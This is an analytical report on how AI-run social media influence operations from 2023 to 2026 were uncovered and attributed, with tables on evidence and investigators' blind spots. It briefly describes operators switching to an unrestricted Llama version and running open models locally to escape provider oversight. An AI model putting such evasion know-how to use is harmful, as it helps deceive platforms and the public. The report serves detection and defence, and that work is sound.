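The earliest well-documented network was exposed by its own posts. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Some accounts had posted these refusals automatically, which led the researchers to fox8, the botnet of 1,140 accounts mentioned earlier that promoted cryptocurrency scams. Programs designed to recognise AI-written text could not distinguish its accounts from human ones. A search for refusals works only when the operator fails to filter them out.

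In October 2024, Clemson University reported a political network of at least 686 accounts on X. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times, mostly in replies supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The operator first used OpenAI's models, then switched to a version of Meta's Llama without the usual restrictions. Some posts again revealed the model that had written them. The researchers did not establish who ran the network.

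Less is public about how investigators found the agent-run campaigns that The New York Times reported in September 2026. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, US intelligence, technology companies and security experts noticed the campaigns and then traced the operators. The story mentions no statistical test.

Its figures also measure different things. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian campaign's accounts, but the story does not give the number of accounts. A few weeks earlier, Meta had removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek article on the same removal, puts their following at about 79,400. The story and the reports of Meta's removal both mention invented Americans in large cities who posted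 anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists. They may well describe the same network, but neither Meta nor the officials have publicly confirmed it. If they do, 35 accounts attracted the whole audience, far too few to show up as a burst in a platform's daily registrations.

One of the two Israeli campaigns was much larger. A US official said that agents run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts to discuss Israel's elections. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. Whether the accounts were created or bought matters for a test on creation dates, because the dates of bought accounts may reflect only the seller's habits. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026)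 reports that Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts. Fewer details are available about the Chinese campaign, which officials called state-backed.

OpenAI had different evidence about the two operations it announced in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names.

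Tests on networks of accounts would have been little use against the Russian centre. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know about the Russian connection. They worked independently and wrote the material themselves, and the deception was about who employed them.

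In October 2026, Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, reported on Spamouflage, a long-running campaign that analysts connect to China. It relied on links to accounts it already knew. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, describes only six accounts. One seemed to replace an account that X had removed, and four had a history of Spamouflage activity. The sixth had more than 200,000 followers and was presented as a blog about Philippine culture, but it now posted divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked or bought it. A test for sudden changes in behaviour might have flagged this account, but it would not have answered that question. Tang's report does not mention AI, so the case is included as a comparison, not as a confirmed AI-run operation.

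| Operation | Known size | How it came to light | Part played by a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 accounts | Refusals posted by mistake | None in the discovery |
| Network reported by Clemson, 2024 | At least 686 accounts | Posts that gave away the model helped | None reported |
| Iranian campaign, 2026 | Nearly 80,000 followers | Noticed by intelligence agencies, companies and security experts | None reported |
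| IntelEye, 2026 | About 1,000 working accounts, or thousands | As above; Meta also detected most accounts | None reported |
| Chinese campaign, 2026 | Not published | As for the Iranian campaign | None reported |
| Russian front centre, 2026 | One centre and a cluster of ChatGPT accounts | Operators' use of ChatGPT | None reported |
| Iranian false journalists, 2026 | Almost 100 articles | Operators' use of ChatGPT | None reported |
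| Spamouflage, 2026 | Six accounts described | Links to known accounts | None reported |

None of these investigations is known to have started with an anomaly test. This weakens the case for such tests, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Companies rarely publish how they first noticed a network, since operators could learn from it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company judges influence networks by their behaviour rather than their content, and uses automated and manual detection to catch those that return. Meta found the financial scams in the report through coordination patterns, structural anomalies or information from partners. Some of that detection probably resembles the tests on similar accounts, but Meta does not give error rates. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are less likely to include careful operators.

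### What each investigator can see

Tips are common partly because each investigator sees a different piece of an operation. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had posted about the US midterm elections. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) reports that Twitter's investigation of one network began with a tip from another company, and that government partners had flagged a second. The security company Mandiant had already written about a third. These three networks had 5, 16 and 37 accounts, and a fourth had 3.

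| Investigator | Evidence available | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Public posts, their timing, followers and links between websites | Devices, login addresses and payments |
| Platforms | Those records, plus private messages and deleted accounts | Activity on other platforms, and which model wrote a post |
| AI companies | Prompts, drafts and patterns of use on their own services | Who saw the finished posts, and anything written with a model on private hardware |

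Outside researchers can compare several platforms, which may be harder for a platform's own staff. DiResta and colleagues followed links from one Twitter account to a TikTok account that was still active, and found what seemed to be the same operator's account on Reddit. But they had no access to Twitter's technical records and could not always determine who was responsible.

Platforms can see whether 40 seemingly unrelated accounts log in from one phone or pay for advertisements with one card. A shared phone or card is much stronger evidence of coordination than similar posts, though families and offices share devices too. Login addresses are less reliable. All six networks had made themselves look American, and one had technical traces pointing to both Iran and Israel. DiResta and colleagues warn that a sophisticated operator can disguise its location, and that a location does not prove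 state involvement.

An AI company may see a plan before anyone has posted anything. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. However, operators who report to a boss or a client have a reason to exaggerate, so the company needs to compare their claims with public evidence. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a China-linked operation whose marketing material boasted of fake social media campaigns. *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (GBH, 2025) reports that these claims matched the operation's online activity.

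This source of evidence disappears when operators run an open model on their own computers. IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek this way, or at least used an open model that its developer could not switch off. The other agent-run campaigns also relied on open Chinese models. If that becomes normal, platforms' technical records will matter more, because the agents still need accounts.

### The evidence needed at each step

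An investigation has to answer separate questions about whether accounts coordinate, whether their owners are real, whether AI runs them, and who is responsible. Evidence for one answer is often weak evidence for the next. The following order keeps the public claim in line with what investigators know:

| Step | Evidence needed | What investigators can then justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag | A result beyond a threshold fixed in advance | Having someone read the accounts |
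| 2. Coordination | A different kind of evidence, and no good innocent explanation | Asking the platform to investigate |
| 3. Inauthenticity | Stolen photographs, one device behind supposed strangers, or other proof of false identities | Suspension, with a right of appeal |
| 4. Use of AI | Prompts or drafts that match the posts, refusals left in the text, or an admission | Calling the network AI-run |
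| 5. Operator | Payments, contracts, internal documents or an admission, with independent support | Naming a person or company |
| 6. State | Evidence that a government ordered, funded or controlled the work | Naming the government, with a stated level of confidence |

At the second step, investigators should look as hard for signs of genuine activity as for signs of coordination. In *The Impact Assessment*, part of a guide from the research group EU DisinfoLab, Grégoire describes how Graphika examined a wave of criticism of Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in 2020. The critics came from many communities, most of them interested in entertainment or culture rather than politics, and more than 60% of the accounts used the main hashtag only once. Graphika concluded that the criticism was organic. An operator with enough accounts could imitate the single posts, but would find it harder to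 give each persona an established place in an unrelated community. Grégoire considers human judgment essential for removing false positives. These errors are serious because a wrong accusation can discredit a real movement.

The fourth step needs its own evidence because people can run false accounts without AI, and honest people can use AI to write. A high score from a text detector is not enough, given how such detectors performed on fox8. Investigators can still justify removing accounts they prove are false, even if they can't prove who or what writes the posts.

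For the fifth step, a link between organisations is usually more persuasive than a shared technique. Meta attributed a network of 51 accounts and pages to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The network promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, and at least one of its personas was probably AI-generated. Meta also connects ANO Dialog with Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign on its platforms. Its evidence includes a contractor that worked for both and similar ways of redirecting web links. The contractor is stronger evidence because other operators could copy the redirects.

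The IntelEye case reached the fifth step more directly, because the company's co-founder admitted that it had run the accounts. He said the work was defensive research and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. His admission settles who ran the accounts, but their purpose is still disputed.

The last step often depends on evidence that governments and companies keep private. Mandiant had only low confidence that the network it studied served Iranian political interests. Meta linked the 35 accounts it removed in 2026 to people based in Iran, while the officials who spoke to the Times called the Iranian campaign state-backed. Even if both were describing the same network, the officials made a stronger claim, and they have not published the evidence outsiders would need to check it.
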